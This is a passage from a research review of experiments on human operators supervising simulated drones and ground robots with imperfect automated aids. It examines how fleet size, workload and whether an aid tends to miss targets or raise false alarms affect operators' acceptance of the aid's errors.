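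The rest of the difficulty with adding vehicles comes from routine servicing. In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, adding a second drone hurt performance less when an autopilot followed the flight path. Studies of ground robots provide similar evidence. Trouvain and Wolf (2002) gave people two, four or eight robots that travelled to inspection sites and waited there for a human to examine them. People completed more inspections with four robots than with two, but no more with eight than with four. The robots' average wait more than doubled between two robots and four, and people had difficulty keeping more than two active at a time.

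Wang and colleagues (2009) had people search for disaster victims by planning the paths of 4, 8 or 12 robots and controlling their cameras. People found the most victims with eight robots, although their workload kept rising as the number of robots increased to 12. Wang and colleagues concluded that, for large teams, automating the driving was more important than improving automated target recognition. If that also holds for drones, a better autopilot could improve checking more than a better target aid would, because it would give operators time to look at the images.

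Operators may give up the least noticeable part of the job first. In an experiment by Chadwick (2006), people supervised one, two or four ground robots. They had to recharge batteries, deal with targets, answer the robots' requests for decisions and notice when a robot was working normally but doing the wrong thing, such as following a poor route. The robots could not recognise these errors, so they gave no warning, just as a target aid gives none when it mislabels a target. Chen and colleagues report that limits on attention caused the most trouble in spotting and correcting these errors.

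### When the fleet changes during a mission

In the experiments so far, participants knew how many vehicles they would have for the whole trial. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) changed the number every few seconds. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips in which coloured dots represented a swarm of drones. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished, and participants had to report which of four colours it was and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

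In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two at a time. For a given swarm size, workload tended to be the same or lower if the swarm had just grown, and the same or higher if it had just shrunk, compared with when its size had not changed since the previous clip. A swarm of 12 could feel easier to someone who had just watched 10 drones than to someone who had just watched 14. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of these small changes.

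The second study had 18 people and swarms of 8 to 24 vehicles, and the swarm size could change by as much as 16. The workload pattern appeared again for changes of four but faded for larger ones. Accuracy now changed instead, with people less accurate after an increase of eight than when the swarm size had stayed the same, and more accurate after a decrease of eight. Hunt and colleagues think that a large jump startles people and makes them start afresh. But they had also predicted that larger jumps would move workload ratings further from the baseline, which didn't happen, so the idea of a fresh start needs to be tested separately.

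Watching dots for seven seconds is very different from supervising armed drones, and participants had no aid to rely on. Still, the results suggest caution about workload ratings in experiments that give each person several fleet sizes, because the rating for four drones may depend partly on whether the person had two or eight just before. Nelson and colleagues and Carretta and colleagues both balanced the order of their trials, which should keep this effect from distorting their averages.

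### Who measured acceptance of wrong outputs?

None of these experiments gives a direct figure for the share of an aid's wrong outputs that people accepted at each fleet size. The table covers the main drone studies.

| Experiment | Number of vehicles or videos | Aid | Wrong outputs accepted at each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff and colleagues (2002) | 1, 2 or 4 | Recommended decisions, 95% or 100% correct | No figure in Chen and colleagues |
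| Wickens and colleagues | 1 or 2 | No target aid | Does not apply |
| Draper and colleagues (2003) | 2 or 4 | Same simulator as Nelson and colleagues | No figure in Nelson and colleagues |
| Ruff and colleagues (2004) | 2 or 4 | Proposed routes and identified targets | No figure in Chen and colleagues |
| Nelson and colleagues | 3 or 5 | Suggested routes, some of them unsafe | No, only response times |
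| Levinthal and Wickens (2005, 2006) | 2 or 4 | Target aid, 60% or 90% reliable | No figure in Chen and colleagues |
| Carretta and colleagues, simulated videos | 1, 2 or 4 | Marked 60% or 90% of targets, plus some ordinary vehicles | Only indirectly: few false alarms, and a lower limit on misses caught |
| Porat and colleagues | 2 or 3 | No target aid | Does not apply |
| Hunt and colleagues | 4 to 24 | No target aid | Does not apply |

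An experimenter could isolate the effect of adding vehicles by keeping the number of images constant. For example, operators could judge 80 images an hour from two, four or eight drones, with an aid that got eight of the images wrong at each fleet size. If operators accepted more of those eight errors with a larger fleet, the cause would have to be the extra displays, switching or servicing. In a second version, each drone could add 20 images an hour, so the results would also include the effect of having more outputs to judge.

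## What happened when the fleet stayed the same and the other work increased?

An operator's work can increase without any extra drones, for instance when headquarters sends more messages or routes change more often. The most thorough test of how this affects the use of a target aid is an experiment from Lin's dissertation, which *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2020) later reanalysed. In it, 101 students each supervised four simulated drones for an hour and did the same two image tasks as in the two-hour tank simulation described earlier. They decided whether to authorise a strike on tanks in a blurred photograph, and they counted green diamonds. The aid was right 80% of the time in both tasks.

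All the students had the same number of images, but about half had far more other work to do. They looked up vehicle data to answer questions, clicked on warning lights, responded to radio calls and compared pairs of digits, while irrelevant chat messages kept arriving. Within each load group, half worked under management by consent and half under management by exception.

Lin gives the two loads as 6 and 14 tasks a minute, but the varying tasks listed in the dissertation add up to 102 events an hour for the light load and 820 for the heavy one, or about 1.7 and 14 a minute. The heavy load may have been from two to eight times the light one. Students did notice the difference, rating their workload at an average of 46 out of 100 under the light load and 57 under the heavy one.

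The extra tasks had the lowest priority, and the students knew that the images mattered more. If they had followed the priorities strictly, the extra work wouldn't have affected how well they handled the images. The cadets who went from three drones to five came close to this, keeping up their performance on the photographs but doing worse on a warning light.

The researchers changed their prediction between the two publications. The dissertation predicted that students would rely more on the aid when they had little to do, because monotony would reduce their effort. Lin and colleagues instead expected students to follow a fairly reliable aid more when they were busy, to save attention, as the attention account in the 2010 review also suggests.

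| Average | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on both image tasks | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Agreement with the aid about tanks | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Agreement with the aid about diamonds | about 75.7% | about 75.5% |
| Images never opened, per image task | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| Tank images never opened | about 6 | 12 |

(The approximate figures follow from other averages in the dissertation.)

Busy students agreed with the aid less often about tanks, by 0.62 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. Their agreement about diamonds changed by only 0.03 standard deviations. Averaged over both tasks, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The results were in the direction the dissertation predicted, but they don't support its reasoning very well, because students with the light load showed no significant loss of engagement and probably weren't tired.

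### Which recommendations did busy students stop following?

A lower agreement rate would be good news if busy students were rejecting more of the aid's errors. It is possible to estimate whether they were. When an operator accepts a correct output, it counts towards both accuracy and agreement, and when the operator wrongly rejects one, it counts towards neither. The two rates can therefore differ only because of the aid's errors:

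accuracy − agreement rate = errors corrected − errors accepted,

with all four expressed as shares of all images.

For tanks, the effect size and the spread of scores imply that accuracy fell by about five percentage points, from roughly 78% to 73%. Agreement with the aid also fell by about five points, so the gap between accuracy and agreement hardly changed. Because each answer was either yes or no, that gap means students corrected about three more of the aid's errors per 100 images than they accepted, under both loads. The aid made 20 errors per 100 images, so students corrected roughly 11 or 12 of them and accepted 8 or 9.

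| Of every 100 tank images (estimates) | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed | 67 | 62 |
| Correct recommendations not followed | 13 | 18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong recommendations not followed | 11 | 11 |

These estimates assume that students answered every image, which isn't quite true, as explained below. They suggest that heavy load led students to give fewer correct answers but made them neither better nor noticeably worse at catching the aid's mistakes.

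The results for the diamonds show a faint sign of the shift that the attention account predicts. Accuracy fell by about three points while agreement stayed the same, so corrected errors outnumbered accepted ones by only about 5.5 per 100 images, down from about 8. But the fall in accuracy was small for a sample of this size and could easily be due to chance.

Simply accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 80%, which is better than the 73% that busy students achieved with tanks. Lin therefore considered the lower agreement a concern, since students were making less use of the aid when they most needed it. That is right if all mistakes are equally bad. But a student who accepted everything would also have approved all 20 wrong recommendations instead of about 9. By the estimates above, busy students avoided 11 errors at the cost of 18 correct recommendations, a trade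 that is worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as failing to follow a correct one. When the error is a strike on a friendly tank, it could do far more harm than that. (Some of the aid's errors went the other way and advised against a justified strike.)

### Why did agreement fall?

After the hour, Lin's students with the heavy load trusted the aid about as much as those with the light load, and a student's trust rating didn't predict how often they agreed with the aid. These ratings don't support the researchers' suggestion that overload might have damaged trust. A questionnaire at the end could miss a loss of trust that lasted only through the busiest minutes, but there is no positive evidence of one.

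Lin and colleagues put more weight on strategy. Conscientious students were especially likely to override the aid under heavy load, "apparently taking charge personally". The correlation between conscientiousness and agreement with the aid about tanks was −0.37 under heavy load and close to zero under light load. Conscientious students with the heavy load also left fewer tank images unopened, so their lower agreement must have come from images they answered. They weren't significantly more accurate, so taking charge apparently didn't help.

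However, two other personality traits, extraversion and agreeableness (the tendency to be cooperative), had nearly the same association with agreement under heavy load. It is hard to see why cooperative people would be especially keen to take over from an aid. Lin tested 60 correlations, between five traits and three measures in two tasks at two loads. Six were significant, when chance alone would produce about three. All six were in the heavy-load group, so load may well change how personality affects the use of an aid, but the explanation based on one particular trait needs another experiment. Nobody seems to have asked the students why they overruled the aid.

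A simpler possibility is that busy students judged the tanks less accurately. Friendly and enemy tanks looked much alike, and a student who hurried would confuse them more often. This lowers agreement even if the student pays no attention to the aid. Suppose an operator ignores an aid of reliability *r* and judges a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*. They agree with the aid when both are right or both are wrong, so

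agreement rate = *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*).

| Operator's own accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement with an 80% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 2% | 74% |
| 70% | 56% | 6% | 62% |

The operator ignores the aid completely in both cases, but the agreement rate drops by 12 points because the operator gets worse at recognising tanks. Someone who looked only at the agreement rate would wrongly conclude that the operator had become more independent of the aid.

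Real students probably followed the aid on some images and judged others for themselves. If load made their own judgement worse but didn't change how often they followed the aid, agreement would fall by 2*r* − 1 times the fall in accuracy, or 0.6 times with an 80% reliable aid. With a five-point fall in accuracy, poorer judgement could therefore account for about three of the five points by which agreement fell. This assumes that students' mistakes were unrelated to the aid's. If both erred on the same blurred photographs, agreement would have fallen less.

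Differences between students also fit this explanation. Students who rated themselves experts at action video games were more accurate with tanks and agreed with the aid more often. If an aid is usually right, people who judge well will usually agree with it, whether or not they take its advice. The expert players also left fewer tank images unopened, which could have raised their agreement rates too.

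Poorer judgement explains the diamond results less well. With eight possible answers, a student who miscounts will seldom get the number the aid highlighted, so more miscounting should have lowered agreement there too. Perhaps students miscounted more often but also accepted the aid's number more often, and the two changes cancelled out. The averages can't confirm this.

The scoring may explain part of the fall. Under management by consent, Lin's formula counted a timed-out image as one on which the student had not agreed. Timeouts therefore lower the recorded rate even if the student treats the answered images as before. Under management by exception, the formula did not count timed-out images separately.

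Busy students left about twice as many tank images unopened, which must have lowered the recorded agreement rate among those working under consent. The size of this effect depends on how many images there were and how the unopened ones were split between consent and exception. Unopened diamond images also rose, from about two to five per student, but agreement on that task did not fall. The scoring therefore probably had a modest effect on the diamond task, unless something else offset it.

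Poorer judgement and timed-out images are therefore enough to explain much of the lower agreement about tanks, without students having decided anything about the aid. However, the results for conscientiousness suggest that some students overruled it deliberately. To find out how many, an experimenter would need to count only answered images and report agreement separately for the aid's correct and wrong recommendations.

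### When leaving an image unopened means approving it

The extra work had its largest effect on whether students opened the images. For tanks, unopened images rose by 0.92 standard deviations, while accuracy fell by 0.49. Students seem to have coped partly by judging fewer photographs. They may have chosen to do this, or they may have noticed some images too late.

An unopened image simply expired under consent, whereas under exception the system carried out the aid's recommendation. An operator could therefore agree with the aid less often on the images they opened while the system acted on more of the aid's recommendations. If *u* is the share of images the operator leaves unopened and *a* is the agreement rate on the rest, and the operator answers every image they open, then under exception

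share of recommendations carried out = *u* + (1 − *u*)*a*.

The next table applies this to an imaginary operator with an 80% reliable aid.

| | Quiet hour | Busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| Images left unopened | 10% | 20% |
| Agreement on opened images | 80% | 78% |
| Agreement on all images, under consent | 72% | 62% |
| Recommendations carried out, under exception | 82% | 82% |
| Errors carried out unseen per 100 images, under exception | 2 | 4 |

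In the busy hour, an experimenter studying consent would record a sharp fall in agreement with the aid. Under exception, the same operator behaviour would leave the aid with as much influence as before, and twice as many of its errors would take effect without anyone seeing them. Reliance, in the sense of acting on an aid without adequate checking, would have increased, even though the operator overruled the aid slightly more often on the images they looked at.

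The students left more images unopened under exception (7.1 per task versus 5.1 under consent) and agreed with the aid somewhat more often (75.6% versus 72.8%). Accuracy didn't differ significantly. Workload ratings didn't either, and Lin suggests that students under exception may have used the attention they saved on other tasks.

Leaving images to the aid could have been sensible, because when the load was heavy it identified tanks more accurately than the students did. On average, a student working under exception would have lost no accuracy by letting some images time out, and would have gained time for other work. This applies the break-even rule from the time budget to images the operator never sees. The rule fails when some errors are much worse than others, because an operator who doesn't open an image can't know whether it contains a friendly tank.

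Among students with the heavy load, those who reported more distress afterwards left more tank images unopened and were less accurate, with correlations of about 0.4 in magnitude. But they didn't agree with the aid noticeably more or less than other students, so someone monitoring only the agreement rate could easily miss an operator who was struggling.

### Strikes on targets that were no longer targets

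In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell recorded mistaken strikes as well as how long drones waited for attention. They kept the fleet at four drones and raised the number of unexpected events from 7 to 13 per half hour. In the busier session, events came in groups of two or three within a minute. New threats and targets appeared, superiors changed their orders, and drones developed faults.

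Occasionally a superior cancelled a target and announced it only in the chat window. An operator who missed the message could let a drone destroy the target anyway. The software followed a strike plan and didn't identify anything, so this doesn't test a target aid. But the mistake resembles accepting a wrong label, because the operator had the information needed to stop the strike and didn't check it against what the system was about to do.

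Together, the 12 participants wrongly destroyed one target in the quieter session and seven in the busier one, a statistically significant difference. The busier session offered more opportunities for this mistake, nominally three per person instead of two. If everyone had met every opportunity, the rates would have been 1 in 24 (4%) and 7 in 36 (19%), so the extra opportunities don't explain the rise. The actual number of opportunities varied by person because a drone had to reach a cancelled target before attacking it.

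The participants used four versions of the software. The most basic listed the strike schedule in a text table, and the second showed it as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The fourth used management by exception, arming and firing automatically. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that the fourth version gave the best performance on several measures but also led to more mistaken strikes on friendly targets.

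Cummings and Mitchell interpret the strikes under exception as a sign of complacency. They think operators let the computer fire without checking its actions against the updated plan. Operators using this version had fewer actions to perform and tended to answer questions about the current situation better than the others did, so a lack of time probably doesn't explain why they let cancelled strikes go ahead.

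The evidence for this is weak, however. Only three people used each version, and the differences in mistaken strikes between versions weren't statistically significant. People with the most basic version also made more mistaken strikes than those with the two in between, and they can't have been relying on the computer to fire, because they armed and fired every weapon themselves. Missing a chat message would explain the mistake in both groups. One group could have missed it because they were busy and the other because they weren't watching closely, but 12 people aren't enough to establish that. The increase from one strike to seven is better evidence, because each person took part in both sessions.

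Operators using the third version were less critical of the computer's advice when they were busier. This version highlighted times when several drones would need attention at once, by muting the colours of the rest of the timeline, and suggested asking for a later deadline. Its predictions for the next five minutes were very likely to be right, but those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less certain. Cummings and Mitchell report that operators allowed for this difference in the quieter session, but in the busier one they treated all the predictions as equally likely. They kept asking for later deadlines, which gave them still more to do, and in that session they scored worse than people with any other version. Only three participants used this version, so their individual habits could have strongly affected these results.

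Some overloaded operators reduced the number of drones they looked after. One concentrated on two at a time, missed three targets and let a drone stray slightly into a dangerous area. Another tried to manage all four, missed six targets, sent a drone through a threat area and left one circling for almost five minutes before noticing. That operator eventually sent two drones home, but too late to rescue the mission. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that concentrating temporarily on fewer drones worked better. If so, deliberately neglecting some drones can be a good strategy, at least when the neglected ones do nothing harmful. In the version that fired automatically, an unwatched drone could still have attacked a cancelled target.

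### Two hours with little to do

If heavy work stops people from opening images, light work might leave them plenty of time to check. The two-hour tank simulation was designed to be undemanding, with about two tasks a minute. Students rated their workload at about 40 out of 100 with the 60% reliable aid and 32 with the 86.7% reliable one. Both ratings were lower than those for Lin's light load.

The students became much less engaged over the two hours (by about 1.3 standard deviations) but not more distressed. After 45 minutes, they began to leave more images unopened in both tasks. A lack of time can't explain this, so a rise in unopened images isn't necessarily a sign of overload.

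With the less reliable aid, accuracy on the tanks held steady for the first 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. The students could see on the map that the drones were approaching the end of their routes, and the researchers think this prompted a final effort. The tasks hadn't become easier, so at least some of the earlier decline must have come from a lack of motivation rather than ability.

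Students agreed with the aid about tanks less often as the session went on. This happened with either aid, but the decline was larger with the less reliable one. Agreement about diamonds showed no clear trend. The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by following the aid more. They suggest that students came to treat judging the aid's advice as one more task, and dropped it as they got tired. That is possible, but a student who ignores the aid still has to study the tanks or guess, so ignoring it would save little effort unless students also became careless about the tanks.

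Agreement fell more with the less reliable aid, more likely because students gradually noticed how often it was wrong than because of carelessness alone. If students' own judgement got worse and nothing else changed, a ten-point fall in their accuracy would lower agreement by just two points with the 60% reliable aid, for which 2*r* − 1 is only 0.2, and by about seven points with the better aid. Early in the session, students with the poorer aid had agreed with it more often than its reliability warranted, so some reduction was sensible. By the end, though, students were agreeing less often than the aids' reliability warranted. Unopened images may also have lowered the recorded agreement rate, as they could have in Lin's experiment.

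Nobody in this simulation had a heavy load, so its results can't separate the effect of having little to do from the effect of spending two hours at the same screen. Agreement with the aid about tanks fell in both experiments, during an hour of heavy work in one and over two hours of light work in the other. A supervisor therefore couldn't tell from a falling agreement rate alone whether to give an operator less work or more.

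## Does it matter whether the aid misses targets or raises false alarms?

Lin's tank aid sometimes raised a false alarm by recommending a strike on a friendly tank, and sometimes missed a target by advising against a strike on an enemy tank. The agreement rate counts both kinds of error together. With an aid that gives alerts, though, an operator catches a false alarm by looking before acting on the alert, but catches a miss only by looking when there has been no alert.

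Joachim Meyer distinguishes between relying on an aid's silence and complying with its alerts. People who rely on its silence attend to other work until an alert comes, and people who comply drop that work when it does. In his account, frequent misses reduce reliance, and frequent false alarms reduce compliance.

A busy operator saves more time by skipping the images an aid leaves unmarked than by accepting its alerts unchecked, because most images are usually unmarked. Suppose an aid marks 20 of 100 images and each check takes 10 seconds. Checking every image takes 1,000 seconds. Accepting the alerts and checking only the unmarked images takes 800 seconds, while checking only the marked images takes 200.

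An aid's silence is also usually correct when targets are rare. The neutral-threshold aid in the cockpit experiment caught 78% of conflicts and gave false alarms for 29% of harmless aircraft. If an aid with those rates screened 1,000 images, 10 of which contained a target, only about one in 320 silent images would contain a target. At 10 seconds per image, an operator would have to check silent images for almost an hour to find one. Trusting the silence will usually seem to work, and an operator who doesn't check may never learn of the missed targets.

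### The Illinois drone experiments

Much of the evidence on the two kinds of error comes from the University of Illinois, where people flew a simulated drone to a series of locations. They reported what was there, searched the camera picture for other targets on the way, and monitored gauges for system faults. In most of these experiments, the aid monitored only the gauges and gave an audible alert when it detected a fault, so pilots had to find the targets themselves. The results therefore show how an aid's errors affect attention, but not whether people accept a wrong label on a target.

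Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, reported two such experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. When an aid had low reliability, people did worse at detecting system faults if it raised false alarms, and worse at their other tasks if it missed faults. Meyer's distinction predicts this pattern, and Dixon and Wickens concluded that reliance and compliance were relatively independent.

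In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) went on to record where pilots looked. Each of the 39 student pilots faced ten gauge faults, which lasted 30 seconds unless the pilot noticed them. One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. The false-alarm-prone aid gave three false alarms and missed one fault, while the miss-prone aid missed three faults and gave one false alarm. Pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

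Some faults occurred while the pilot was simply flying along (quiet periods) and others while the pilot was inspecting a target (busy periods).

| Average | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on camera picture, quiet | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Gaze on gauges, quiet | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Targets found along the way, quiet | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
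| Gauge faults detected, quiet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gauge faults detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a fault, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges, busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

Pilots with the miss-prone aid spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots with no aid, and less time looking at the camera picture than pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid. They also tended to find fewer targets, though that difference was only marginally significant. The extra time on the gauges didn't make them better at detecting faults. When an alert sounded, they looked at the gauges within about four seconds, as quickly as pilots with the perfect aid.

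Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, nearly as long as unaided pilots took after a fault. In quiet periods, they also looked at the gauges about as much as unaided pilots did, so the aid saved them no attention even though it seldom missed a fault. Wickens and colleagues estimate that once pilots looked, they spent about another seven seconds making sure the alert was real. That estimate is doubtful because it subtracts one average from another, and the two don't seem to cover the same faults. Unaided pilots, for example, responded after 11.5 seconds on average but first looked after 19.

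All the pilots caught every fault in the quiet periods, including those the aids had missed. Both imperfect aids led to much worse detection in the busy periods, especially the false-alarm-prone one. But that aid flagged nine of the ten faults, so most of the faults its users overlooked were probably ones it had alerted them to. The pilots were ignoring or putting off correct warnings, which is a different problem from failing to notice the aid's errors.

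### Do false alarms damage both kinds of trust?

The gaze measurements suggested that false alarms also make people check when the aid is silent, but each pilot had experienced only a few errors. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, exposed people to many more. Thirty-two students did a joystick tracking task while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In each of 80 half-minute trials, they had to judge whether the needle had left a safe range, which it did in half of the trials.

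Two of the groups had aids that were 60% reliable. The false-alarm-prone aid signaled all 40 faults but also gave an alert in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The miss-prone aid never gave a false alarm but signaled only 8 of the 40 faults. The table shows how often students' answers matched the aid's.

| | Agreed with a correct alert | Agreed with a correct silence | Agreed with a false alarm | Agreed with a wrong silence |
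|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect aid | 96% | 93% | None occurred | None occurred |
| False-alarm-prone aid | 93% | 92% | 35% | None occurred |
| Miss-prone aid | 100% | 82% | None occurred | 5% |

Students accepted about a third of the false alarms but overlooked only a twentieth of the faults their aid missed. Given the number of trials of each kind, these rates mean an overall accuracy of about 82% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 89% with the miss-prone one. Both groups did much better than their aids alone, but on average they were worse at telling faults from normal readings than students who had no aid.

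Misses reduced students' reliance on the aid's silence but not their compliance with its alerts. Students with the miss-prone aid took 0.37 seconds to respond to a correct alert, about the same as those with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked before responding. They also tracked less accurately than students with the perfect aid in trials where no alert sounded. If they had trusted the silence, which was always right, they could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on tracking. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance.

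They offer several possible reasons. Frequent alerts may themselves be distracting. A false alarm is also easier to notice than a miss, so people may come to see the aid as generally unreliable without distinguishing between its errors. Or people may keep an eye on the gauge so that they can judge the next alert faster, although their responses were slower.

Students overlooked few of the faults that the aid missed, but drone operators would probably overlook more. A needle that left the safe range stayed outside it for at least 18 seconds unless the student responded, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right, so students learned about every miss within half a minute. The aid also missed four faults in every five, so students had little choice but to monitor the needles themselves. An operator whose aid misses one target in twenty, and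 who gets no feedback, has much less reason to keep looking. Dixon and colleagues also kept the task load constant, so their figures can't show which errors become harder to catch when people are busy.

### When is an aid worse than none?

The 70% break-even point that Wickens and Dixon estimated from 20 studies has a standard error of 14 percentage points. One standard error either side gives a range of 56% to 84%, which covers most of the imperfect aids in this section. The break-even point is therefore a rough guide. An aid that is 65% reliable isn't necessarily harmful, nor is one that is 75% reliable necessarily useful.

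In Wickens and Dixon's synthesis, performance depended more strongly on the aid's reliability when workload was high. They inferred that busy people depend on even a poor aid because it leaves them more attention for their other tasks. This inference is indirect, since the synthesis compared how well people performed, not how often they checked.

Researchers disagree about what people do with an aid below the break-even point. Wickens and Colcombe say that people may go on depending on it. An Army chapter on tank gunners, described below, cites the same synthesis for the claim that operators often ignore the alerts. People who completely ignored a poor aid should do about as well as people without one, so if they do worse, the aid is still affecting them, either because they follow some of its wrong outputs or because it distracts them. The Illinois pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid delayed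 responding to its alerts and still did worse than unaided pilots.

The break-even point also depends on how well people can do the job alone. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006), the Illinois experiment closest to this report's subject, used the drone simulator to test an aid that detected military targets. The targets were very hard to find, and even an aid with 60% reliability improved performance. Quite a poor aid can help someone who would otherwise miss many targets, but it could help little with the gauge faults because pilots caught nearly all of them unaided.

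Wickens, Dixon and Johnson also varied whether people gave priority to finding targets or to their other task. This made more difference with the miss-prone aid, as expected if catching its errors depends on how much attention people give to the picture. When people gave more attention to the task that the false-alarm-prone aid supported, overall performance got worse. Telling a busy operator to concentrate on the target aid could therefore harm performance if most of its alerts are wrong. Dixon and colleagues reported that false alarms also disrupted the other task at least as much as misses did.

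### An experiment in which more false alarms helped

In the cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, pilots did better when the aid raised more false alarms and missed fewer conflicts. Twelve student pilots used aids with the neutral threshold, and another 12 used aids with the low threshold. All of them could see the aircraft on a traffic display even when no alert had sounded.

Pilots with the low-threshold aids were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with an average d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89. Their tracking error was about 11% lower, which suggests they trusted the aid's silence more and spent less time checking the traffic. False alarms slowed their responses by about a second, but only under some conditions, such as when tracking was easy. With simple on-off alerts, lowering the threshold made pilots rely more on silence and comply more with alerts.

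Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. The aids were about equally good at detecting conflicts. Some of the benefit may have come from waiting, since flight paths became clearer with time. The two experiments also used different pilots.

The results conflict with those of the gauge experiments partly because the experiments compared different things. Wickens and Colcombe compared an aid that made equal numbers of misses and false alarms with a lower-threshold aid that made more false alarms. They did not test an aid that made mainly misses. With the lower-threshold aid, 72% of alerts were correct, compared with 40 out of 72 (56%) in the experiment with the hard-to-read gauge. Pilots were also far more accurate than the aid, whose d′ was about 1.4. When people can see the raw data and judge them well, an alert can be useful as a reminder to look. Wickens and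 Colcombe warn against assuming that this benefit would continue with much lower thresholds or much rarer conflicts, when most alerts would be false.

### Gunners who also ran a robot

The US Army tested target cues on people who acted as tank gunners while also operating a ground robot. Jessie Chen describes two of these experiments in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*. As the tank drove along a route for about 15 minutes, participants had to find and shoot at 10 enemy soldiers and report 10 civilians. They also used the robot to look for targets elsewhere and answered a spoken question every 33 seconds.

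An aid showed the direction of enemy soldiers through a belt with eight vibrating units, sometimes with a dot on a small diagram as well. It gave no cues about civilians, so the number of civilians people reported indicates how much they were searching on their own.

In the first experiment, 20 students used cues that were always right. The cues greatly improved their detection of enemy soldiers and helped them with the robot. But they reported only 28% of the civilians, compared with 45% without cues. The aid was designed to cue only enemies, so not cueing civilians wasn't an error. Even so, the result shows that people who work from one alert to the next overlook things the aid doesn't detect.

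The second experiment tested 24 students with two kinds of imperfect aid, both 60% reliable. The false-alarm-prone aid cued all 10 enemies and gave eight false alarms. The miss-prone aid cued only two enemies and gave no false alarms. Each participant worked at three levels of task load. At the easiest level, the robot drove itself and participants only watched its video. At the next, they also examined still images and sent reports on the targets. At the hardest, they drove the robot by remote control. Average workload ratings rose from 61 to 70 to 78 across the three levels. Participants always had one robot, so the experiment tests the effect of task load but not of the number of vehicles.

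| Enemy soldiers found | Watching the robot's video | Also examining images | Driving the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone aid | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| Miss-prone aid | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Lowest possible share of uncued enemies found (miss-prone aid) | 51% | 42% | 38% |

The last row is calculated as follows. With the miss-prone aid, gunners found an average of 6.1 of the 10 enemies in the easiest condition. The aid had cued only two of the 10, so gunners must have found an average of at least 4.1 of the eight it missed. Even with the heaviest load, gunners found some of the enemies that the aid missed.

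Gunners found fewer enemies with both aids when they had more to do with the robot. From the easiest condition to the hardest, detection fell by 11 percentage points with the miss-prone aid and 13 with the false-alarm-prone aid, which cued every enemy. The effect of load did not differ significantly between the aids. Gunners may have had less time to turn the turret and shoot, so the decline with the miss-prone aid doesn't by itself show that they relied more on the absence of a cue as a sign that no enemy was there.

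Chen found a clearer pattern after dividing participants by their scores on a questionnaire about attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it as needed. With the miss-prone aid, low scorers missed more enemies as the load grew, and the difference between watching the robot and driving it was statistically significant. High scorers missed about the same number regardless of load. Chen concludes that only people with poor attentional control become complacent under a heavy load.

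That conclusion goes beyond what the data support. Only 12 people used the miss-prone aid, and the difference between high and low scorers among them was not significant. Finding a significant change in one group of about half a dozen people and no clear change in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

The evidence better supports a difference in how people with high and low scores responded to the aids overall. Low scorers found more enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one, while high scorers did about equally well with both. Low scorers seem to have followed alerts readily and relied too much on the absence of alerts. High scorers didn't follow all the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts, but with the miss-prone aid they looked around more and reported more civilians. The two groups gave similar trust ratings, so the ratings alone wouldn't have revealed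 the difference.

The kind of error also affected how well people supervising several vehicles detected targets, edited routes and understood the situation. In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) had people manage four ground robots with RoboLeader, software that recommended route changes. Its recommendations were prone to either misses or false alarms, at either 60% or 90% reliability. The experiment always used four robots, so it can't show whether misses or false alarms become harder to handle as a fleet grows.

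### Making both errors equally noticeable

A false alarm usually attracts attention and a miss doesn't, so the experiments above may partly reflect how easily people noticed each error. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this difference in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose misses and false alarms were equally noticeable. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), by one of the same researchers, describes one perfect version of the aid and three that were 70% reliable, whose errors were mostly misses, mostly false alarms or a balance of the two.

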